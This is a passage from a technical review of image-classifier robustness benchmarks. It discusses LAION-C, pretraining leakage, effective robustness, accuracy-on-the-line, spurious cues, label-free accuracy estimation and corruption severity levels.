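If a distortion destroys all trace of the object, a low score is not evidence of a weakness in the model. To check whether the LAION-C distortions do this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the distortions applied.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
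| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The images contain enough information for much higher scores. The same experiment shows how strongly exposure to the distortions can affect scores, since the network's design didn't change. For this reason, Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C's distortions except for analysis.

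Fine-tuning also raised the model's score to 89.8% on Geometric shapes and 67.4% on Stickers, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of starting scores for these, so the size of the gain is uncertain. At the highest strength of Stickers, the fine-tuned model scored only 14.3%. The patches cover about 92% of the object at that level, so there may be little left to recognise.

### How the models compare with people

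The 19 people were students with normal or corrected eyesight. Each saw 600 images in a dark room, for a total of 11,400 across the group. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy. They practised on other distortions first so they would not get used to the ones in the test.

The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, but people did better than every model at the strongest level of Vertical lines. Older studies, including Dodge and Karam's, had found that people did much better than models. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models have become better at handling unexpected images, not just the kinds of damage in their training data.

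Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in this comparison is the best of about six people, and someone with more time might do better. The models' largest leads are on distortions that cover the object or change its brightness. When an object is almost completely hidden, a model may get the right label from the background that is still visible, without recognising the object.

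The models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose both are right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the images. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is $0.18/0.48$, or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. The models in the study reached about 0.45 at most, no higher than older models had reached on other images.

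Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that take images and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. Both models date from 2024, so these scores don't describe current models.

### Pretraining and multi-domain benchmarks

The same problem affects benchmarks such as PACS and Office-Home, where most methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that using a pretrained model makes its whole pretraining dataset part of the data used in development.

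Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for signs of this by training a ResNet-50 in two ways. One version kept the ImageNet features fixed and trained only the last layer, while the other trained the whole network on the benchmark's training domains. The table also gives each test domain's FID from ImageNet, where lower means more similar images.

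| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

On photographs, training the whole network lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues infer that accuracy there comes mostly from ImageNet pretraining, not from what the network learned by comparing domains. A method could therefore rank higher just by preserving the pretrained features well. On sketches, however, which look least like ImageNet, training on the other domains raised accuracy by 31 points.

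Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using networks pretrained without labels. With one such pretrained network, accuracy on Office-Home averaged 43.4% when they trained only the last layer and 57.3% when they trained the whole network, so the odd result disappeared. This doesn't prove that the leak had gone, because the network had still learned from ImageNet's photographs, and features learned without labels may need more adjustment to be useful for classification.

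Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains. This limits the benefit of using test data to choose settings, because one choice has to suit all the domains. On DomainNet and NICO++ (a set of photographs with different backgrounds), testing on three domains instead of one cut that benefit by 35% to 79%. When the team reran ten methods under its new rules, the ranking changed.

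Web-scale pretraining makes the problem worse, because the training data probably includes the drawings as well as the photographs. Son and colleagues, who developed CLIP-DCA, also compared every pair of domains using a network that estimates how unusual an image is relative to a reference set. Domains from the same benchmark clustered together, so moving from one to another is a smaller change than you would expect from their names.

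Retraining CLIP without certain domains would be very expensive, so Son and colleagues tried to make it forget DomainNet. They trained CLIP until a classifier could no longer tell its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise. At the same time, they trained it on ordinary captioned images so that it would keep its other abilities. They trained the control model only on the captioned images.

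| Test images | Control | After forgetting DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| DomainNet, photographs | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet, photographs | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5% | 30.7% |

CLIP's score fell by almost 12 points on DomainNet's sketches but by less than one on ImageNet-Sketch, so it seems to have lost something specific to DomainNet rather than its general ability to recognise sketches. The method is therefore a poor substitute for a model trained without the domain, and the experiment with LAION-Natural is stronger evidence.

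### Is exposure a legitimate route to reliability?

Someone who needs a classifier for foggy roads may not care whether it generalises to fog or learned about fog from the web. If the training data cover the images the model will receive in use, exposure is a good way to make it reliable. The LAION experiments support this. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

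If a model has seen similar corruptions in training, a good ImageNet-C score is weaker evidence that it will handle new ones. Comparisons between models are also less fair, since one model may have seen many more blurred images than another.

The reply works only if someone knows what the training data cover. Developers often don't disclose this, and a broad description such as "includes drawings" isn't enough, because accuracy can differ widely between kinds of drawing. Son and colleagues found that CLIP, before any unlearning, had an accuracy of 57.9% on DomainNet's sketches but 12.1% on its quick drawings.

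Li and colleagues think that models trained on LAION have probably seen all realistic corruptions, which is why they had to make the corruptions in LAION-C so artificial. If they are right, most users will rarely need a model that can handle unfamiliar damage, which is the ability LAION-C measures. But web images are mostly pictures that someone chose to publish. A fault in a hospital scanner or a factory camera may produce thousands of damaged images that never reach the web, and that damage would be unfamiliar to a model trained on web data.

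## Does a score on one shift predict performance on another?

Models that do well on one shifted test set usually do well on others, but mostly because they are more accurate overall. Once ordinary accuracy is accounted for, robustness to synthetic corruptions only weakly predicts robustness to most natural shifts. It predicts better when the natural shift resembles the synthetic one, as real blur does. Even the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can disappear or reverse, especially when models rely on a cue that is misleading in the new images.

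A natural distribution shift is one found in unedited images. Research on these shifts repeatedly uses five test sets from the earlier CLIP experiments: ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt ImageNet test set), ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions), ImageNet-R (30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions), ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified) and ImageNet-Sketch. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover 200.

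### Effective robustness

Suppose model A gets 80% of ordinary images right and 75% of shifted ones, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted images but loses 14 points to A's five. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Rohan Taori and colleagues use this pair to argue that a robustness score should allow for ordinary accuracy. They define effective robustness as

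$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ would have. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy usually get 70% on the shifted images, A has an effective robustness of +5 points. If those with 90% usually get 83%, B's is −7.

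To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of 78 models trained on ImageNet without special robustness methods. They put both axes on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fitted a straight line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and slightly looser for ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$).

A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the shifted data. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of neighbouring video frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. Their effective robustness rose because their accuracy on the original frames fell even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a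 method produces in the same network, and a useful method has to improve both measures.

### Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over?

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions, including 38 synthetic corruptions. Many special training methods gave large effective robustness on the corruptions, but few gave any on natural shifts. Among models trained with such methods or with extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The corresponding correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05.

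The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though the benefit was small and unreliable. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the baseline. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Shrinking ImageNet's training set by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone does not seem to explain the benefit.

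The correlation of 0.24 may be low partly because models showed little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The largest among the more accurate models was about two points, and sampling error could hide differences that small. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts. They also found that some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions gave models little effective robustness on new datasets.

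ImageNet-A behaved differently because its makers kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The test set is hard mainly for models like ResNet-50, so fast progress on it is weak evidence of progress on natural shifts in general.

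### The case for synthetic tests

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the idea that robustness to synthetic corruptions has little to do with real images. Their most direct test used 1,000 Flickr photographs, found by searching for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". They compared each model's error on these photographs with its average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

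| Model | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 65% | 58.7% |
| with speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59% | 54.8% |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 58% | 54.3% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns. DeepAugment with AugMix is best on both, and here too better clean accuracy can't explain its lead over the ordinary ResNet-50.

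The size of the improvement carries over less well. DeepAugment with AugMix cuts error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by seven on real blur. AugMix alone beats ImageNet-21K pretraining by five points on synthetic blur but only 0.4 on real blur, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 photographs. ImageNet-C therefore seems to exaggerate the advantage of augmentation over extra data.

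Augmentation also helped on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error there from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes stayed at about 8%. Speckle noise lowered the error on ImageNet-R only to 62.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the larger gains to augmentations that distort texture.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" also tests two shifts that leave texture mostly alone. In StreetView StoreFronts, a model identifies the type of business from pictures of shop fronts. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix reduced the French error to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. DeepFashion Remixed changes the size, viewpoint, zoom or visibility of clothes. No method improved results on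 it by much more than the method's accuracy on unshifted pictures would predict.

The table simplifies their conclusions about four general ways to improve robustness. A dash means that the paper gives no verdict.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothes | Shop fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | helps | helps | helps | helps | little or no help | – |
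| Self-attention layers | helps | helps | helps | little or no help | little or no help | – |
| Varied augmentation | helps | helps | little or no help | helps | little or no help | little or no help |
| Pretraining on more data | helps | helps | helps | little or no help | little or no help | – |

How much pretraining helps on ImageNet-R depends on the pretraining data. ImageNet-21K hardly helped, but pretraining on Instagram images cut one network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so that network may already have been trained on images like those in ImageNet-R.

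Larger models may be more robust only because they are more accurate in general. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on image changes that grow gradually stronger, and larger versions of DeiT3, a vision transformer, lost less accuracy on them. But size no longer helped once ordinary accuracy was controlled for, with a partial correlation of −0.36 between size and accuracy on the changed images.

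### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their analysis, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped on every shift, which fits the weak correlations in Taori and colleagues' study.

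The underlying disagreement is about which real-world shifts ImageNet-C represents. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That is fair for blur and partly fair for texture, but not for the shift to French shop fronts, and they didn't test real snow, fog or low-light noise. ImageNetV2, the main yardstick in the other study, contains mostly clear photographs, so there is little reason to expect training against blur and noise to help on it. It may also be a milder shift than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and others that most of the 11-to-14-point drop comes from statistical bias in how the images were selected, and that the corrected drop is 3.6 points.

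A synthetic score is thus reasonable evidence about natural images with similar damage, and weak evidence about new places, viewpoints or kinds of object.

### Accuracy on the line

The baseline in effective robustness depends on a regular relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for this relation in more than 3,000 models. They used a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, they often found a nearly straight line:

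$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}})+b.$$

With $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, a model with 84% accuracy on the original data would get 76% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% would get 92%.

The table shows how much of the variation between models the line explains, where 1 means all of it.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
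| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | new camera traps | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | new camera traps | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

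When accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 is plotted against accuracy on CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours lie on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer or on more CIFAR-10 images moves a model along the line, not above it. Pretraining on other data changes the line for iWildCam but not for the satellite images.

Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, shows no clear linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the same as random guessing, to 95% at the new one.

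### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line follows from geometry. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers $x$ with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and the images of each class form a round cloud centred on $y\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}})=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

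Now let the shift shrink or stretch the class centre by a factor $\alpha$, push it a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the baseline above.) Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

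The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second measures how much of the random push lies along the classifier's weights. In many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so this term is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. All the classifiers therefore lie close to the same line.

The result holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If $\Delta$ points against a feature they rely on, the second term can be large, and it differs between classifiers.

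The model may also explain why Gaussian noise fits badly. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be correlated, whereas the noise changes each pixel independently. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations as CIFAR-10's images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### When better models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, went back to Camelyon17 and found models whose accuracy at the new hospital rose as their accuracy at the familiar ones fell. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer many times for between one and ten rounds. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty when two of them relied on the same features:

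$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the vector of features that the frozen network computes for image $x$, and $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how sensitive classifier $i$ is to each feature. The penalty pushes the classifiers to use different features, so their accuracies span a much wider range than those of classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

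For many of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell as ordinary accuracy increased. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the fall because they compared only fully trained models and mixed different networks in one plot. When they analysed their own results this way, the downward trend disappeared. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird in training but often doesn't in testing.

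Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used training-domain validation, which selects the model with the highest accuracy on the training domains. This method rejects any model that gives up some of that accuracy for higher accuracy on other domains, so researchers who use it can't find out whether the trade was worthwhile.

Inverse correlations do occur, but the evidence doesn't show that they are common, and Teney and colleagues say their frequency is hard to estimate. Their clearest Camelyon17 results come from retraining only the last layer of a network. The trade-off on this dataset isn't inevitable, because methods that use extra knowledge about the task have beaten Teney and colleagues' best models on both measures.

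In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one way the correlation can turn negative. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was linked to its region, and corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted these labels perfectly, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the standard test set. The correlation was positive without label noise, and weaker but still positive when training on noisy labels stopped before the fit was perfect.

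Their explanation is that a network memorises wrong labels by giving small weights to many irrelevant features. Suppose a linear classifier gives 100 such features a weight of 0.1 each. On familiar data, their effects mostly cancel out. If a shift moves each feature by 0.2 in the harmful direction, the classifier's output changes by $100\times0.1\times0.2=2$, which reverses every decision with a margin below 2. More training data can make this worse because it adds more wrong labels to memorise. In their linear simulation with label noise, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

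Noise in half the labels is extreme, though, and far exceeds what ImageNet's organisers found in their own test set. The result also requires the shift to move images against the classifier's weights, which a random change to a high-dimensional image would rarely do strongly.

### Are the benchmarks testing the wrong thing?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, like the grass behind a cow. Many domain generalisation methods aim to stop models from using such cues. Salaudeen (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that popular benchmarks can't show whether they succeed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

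1. Relying on a spurious cue raises accuracy where the cue holds and lowers it where the cue misleads.
2. A test of reliance on the cue must therefore include data in which using it does harm.
3. On such data, models that gain ordinary accuracy by using the cue should lose shifted accuracy.
4. On many popular benchmarks, higher ordinary accuracy goes with higher shifted accuracy, and plain training (ERM) often does best.
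5. These benchmarks therefore lack the harmful shifts that they are supposed to test.

If this is right, the ERM results say little about whether the specialised methods work. Salaudeen calls such datasets "misspecified".

An invented example shows which part of the argument is correct. Suppose shape identifies an object correctly 75% of the time in any dataset, while colour does so 90% of the time in the training data. One model classifies every image by shape, another classifies every image by colour, and a third uses colour for a random half of the images and shape for the rest.

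| Images judged by colour | Training domain, colour right 90% | Test 1, colour right 80% | Test 2, colour right 60% | Test 3, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

In Test 1, colour is less reliable than in training, but the model that depends on it completely still scores highest, and the three accuracies rise together. A benchmark like this would give higher scores for the reliance it was meant to expose. Tests 2 and 3 rank the models correctly. Colour is still right more often than not in Test 2, so the cue doesn't have to be reversed to get the correct ranking. For these models, it only has to become less reliable than the alternative.

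Colored MNIST tests methods on a reversed cue. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses a version where the link between colour and label is +90% and +80% in two domains and −90% in a third. Standard methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding a +70% domain didn't close the gap, but adding a −80% domain brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. Unless the training data contain some sign that the cue can reverse, little in training discourages a method from relying on it.

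### Objections

The weakest step is inferring from a positive correlation that there is no harmful shift. Suppose two models judge half the images by colour and the rest by shape, and one is right about shape 60% of the time and the other 75%. Their accuracy is 75% and 82.5% in the training domain, and 35% and 42.5% in Test 3. The second model is better in both, even though the colour cue has reversed. Test 3 is still a good benchmark, because the second model would score 75% if it ignored colour. The positive correlation may only mean that the models differ more in general skill than in how much they use the cue.

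Sanyal and colleagues deliberately linked region and label in their satellite-image training data. When the labels had no noise, accuracy under the shift still correlated positively with accuracy on the standard test set.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers another possible explanation for why specialised methods fail to beat ERM. It argues that these methods suit simple cues that shift strongly, such as the colours in Colored MNIST, while the shifts in DomainBed may be too subtle and complex for them to isolate. Harmful cues could then be present without any current method finding them. In the paper's Colored MNIST experiments, more training data also narrowed the gap between ERM and a model that saw only grey digits. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69% and the grey-digit model scored 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90% and 93%.

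The argument counts against using these benchmarks to judge whether a method removes spurious cues, but they may still serve other purposes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses a distinction from an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+, between correlation shift, where spurious links change, and diversity shift, where the test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered. Sketches in PACS are largely a diversity shift, so accuracy on them is a reasonable measure of how well a model classifies sketches, whatever it shows about spurious cues.

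Later work complicates the claim that harmful shifts are missing. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search existing test sets for groups of images on which better models do worse. Using their method, OODSelect, they report finding such groups in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. The harmful images may thus already be there, hidden by the overall average.

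Finding such images through a deliberate search doesn't prove that a natural shift has reversed a cue, because Teney and colleagues cite work that found a similar subset within CIFAR, an ordinary dataset. Mislabelled images would also produce this pattern, since a better model's predictions are less likely to match a wrong label. However, Salaudeen and colleagues report that their groups are coherent in content, which is evidence against labelling error as the only explanation.

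Large models still make mistakes because of spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on examples built around such cues, and the best model scored 37.9%. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to take the linear trends on older benchmarks as proof that the problem is solved.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

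A user with new images but no labels can try to estimate a model's accuracy from its predictions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses several models for this. Where accuracy follows a line, the share of images on which two networks give the same label tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the user can proceed as follows:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the original data and on the new data.
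2. Convert both to the probit scale and fit a line.
3. Put a model's known accuracy on the original data into that line to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy on new images using only one model. The user sets a confidence threshold on labelled original data so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model classifies 80% of the original images correctly and has a confidence of at least 0.6 on 80% of the original images, the threshold is 0.6. If only 55% of the new images reach 0.6, the estimated accuracy on them is 55%.

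These estimates can be quite accurate on familiar benchmarks. In *ALSA* (2025), thresholded confidence was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points on one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, 4.6 on another and 2.3 on CIFAR-10-C. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 4.8, 8.0 and 6.6 points. The ALSA method uses the model's raw outputs instead of its confidence. One of its two versions cut the 4.6-point error to 0.6, but both did worse than thresholded confidence on CIFAR-10-C.

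Each method depends on an assumption that the new data can violate. The agreement method works only if the results follow a linear trend, and those on Camelyon17 do not. Thresholded confidence works only if the model becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. Self-learning on the test images makes a network overconfident, which could make the accuracy estimate from thresholded confidence too high.

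Both methods can fail when a cue is reversed. In Test 3, colour is right only 10% of the time, but the colours are as clear as before, so a model that relies on them would stay just as confident. Two such models would also agree as often as before. Both methods would therefore estimate the models' accuracy at near 90%.

A drop in agreement between different kinds of model can be a sign of such a shift. If a colour-only model and a shape-only model make errors independently, they agree on 70% of images in the training domain and 30% in Test 3. The drop shows that something has changed, but agreement would fall by the same amount if shape had become misleading and colour had stayed reliable. Someone has to label a few of the new images to find out which model to trust.

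## What do severity levels and averages hide?

The mCE combines all severity levels and corruptions into one number, so it doesn't show that images at the same severity level can be damaged by very different amounts, or that models with the same average error can fail on very different images. Weighting corruptions by how often they occur, or comparing the worst results instead of the average, can change how models rank.

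### How much damage does each level do?

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the damage at each level by comparing corrupted images with their originals. They applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a labelled box around each object, and used three measures:

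- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the two images pixel by pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared difference, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$, in decibels (dB). Lower values mean more damage, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Identical images score 1.
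- LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images to a neural network and measures the distance between their features. Identical images score 0, and higher values mean more damage.

You can check the PSNR figures against the ImageNet-C code. Gaussian noise at level 1 has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the MSE should be 0.0064 and the PSNR 21.9 dB. Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 dB. The small difference makes sense because the code clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1, which removes some of the noise.

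| PSNR in dB | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

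The severity levels are unevenly spaced. Each step of Gaussian noise roughly doubles the squared error, but fog hardly changes between levels 3 and 4. The levels are not always in order either, since elastic transformation does the most damage at level 2 by both PSNR and LPIPS. The amount of distortion at a given level also varies between corruptions. At level 3, frost has a PSNR of 9.7 dB and JPEG compression has 26.7 dB, so frost causes about 50 times the squared error.

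More measured damage does not always make an image harder to classify. At level 5, brightness changes pixels more than Gaussian noise does, yet AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 88.6% on the noise. Brightening shifts many pixels by a similar amount, which lowers PSNR a lot but leaves shapes recognisable. The measures can also rank corruptions differently. The mildest fog does more damage than the strongest JPEG compression by PSNR, but by LPIPS the strongest compression (0.416) is slightly worse than the strongest fog (0.404). Becker and colleagues therefore present their measurements as descriptions of how strong the damage is, not predictions of how hard the task will be.

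### One name, two kinds of blur

Researchers who study image quality have their own sets of distortions, with levels meant to look evenly spaced to people. Becker and colleagues measured one such set, which other researchers had used to train ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality. The set includes "Gaussian blur", which is also one of ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions.

| Level | ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur | ARNIQA's Gaussian blur |
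|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 dB | no measurable change |
| 2 | 24.3 dB | 35.6 dB |
| 3 | 22.9 dB | 27.4 dB |
| 4 | 21.9 dB | 24.2 dB |
| 5 | 20.8 dB | 21.3 dB |

ARNIQA's level 3 blur matches ImageNet-C's level 1. The LPIPS values for these two levels are also close, at 0.161 and 0.171. Good results "up to level 3" on ARNIQA's set therefore cover much weaker blur than the same claim on ImageNet-C. The published SSIM values don't seem comparable between the two sets, because they differ by a factor of about 12 at level 5, where the two blurs have similar PSNR.

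Becker and colleagues' software can choose the level whose measured damage is closest to a target value, which makes different sets easier to compare, but it can't produce damage beyond a set's strongest level. They note that some models stay fairly stable over all five levels and then get much worse under stronger damage, so a good score at level 5 may only mean that the test didn't include strong enough damage.

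### Effects on object detectors

To test how severity levels affect a model, the same team built COCO-Degradation. It applies 59 operations, each at five levels, to 5,000 COCO photographs. Of these operations, 19 are in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 come from the image-quality set and 16 imitate faults in cameras and their electronics. The main test used YOLOv10-m, an object detector, which names each object and draws a box around it. Missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes all lower its score, which is measured as mean average precision.

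Corruptions at the same severity level had very different effects on the detector. The ImageNet-C operations generally lowered its score more than the image-quality ones did, and some of the electronic faults caused abrupt failures unlike those in the other two sets.

The comparison between the first two sets is less certain than it looks. According to the published measurements, five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise, left the images unchanged at every level. If the detector received these unchanged images, that would explain part of the difference. By contrast, even the mildest JPEG compression has a PSNR of 4.9 dB, which is worse than any ImageNet-C corruption at any level and is probably a mistake.

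In this test, elastic transformation moves objects but not the boxes that mark the correct answers. A detector can therefore lose points for correctly locating a displaced object.

### Is the object still visible at level 5?

As with LAION-C, low scores are only informative if the object can still be recognised. The results of DINOv3, the network with an mCE of 19.6, suggest that it can in most ImageNet-C images, even at level 5. Its error is roughly 15% on corrupted images and 11.6% on clean ones. Suppose that levels 1 to 4 add no errors at all, so that all the extra mistakes come from level 5. Its error there would be

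$$5\times15\%-4\times11.6\%\approx29\%.$$

In practice the milder levels must cause some mistakes too, so the network probably gets more than 70% of level 5 images right. But this is an average over 15 corruptions, and two of them could still be completely unreadable at level 5. The network may also get some images right by using the background. Testing people on each corruption at level 5 would show more directly whether the images are readable.

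### When mild damage costs more

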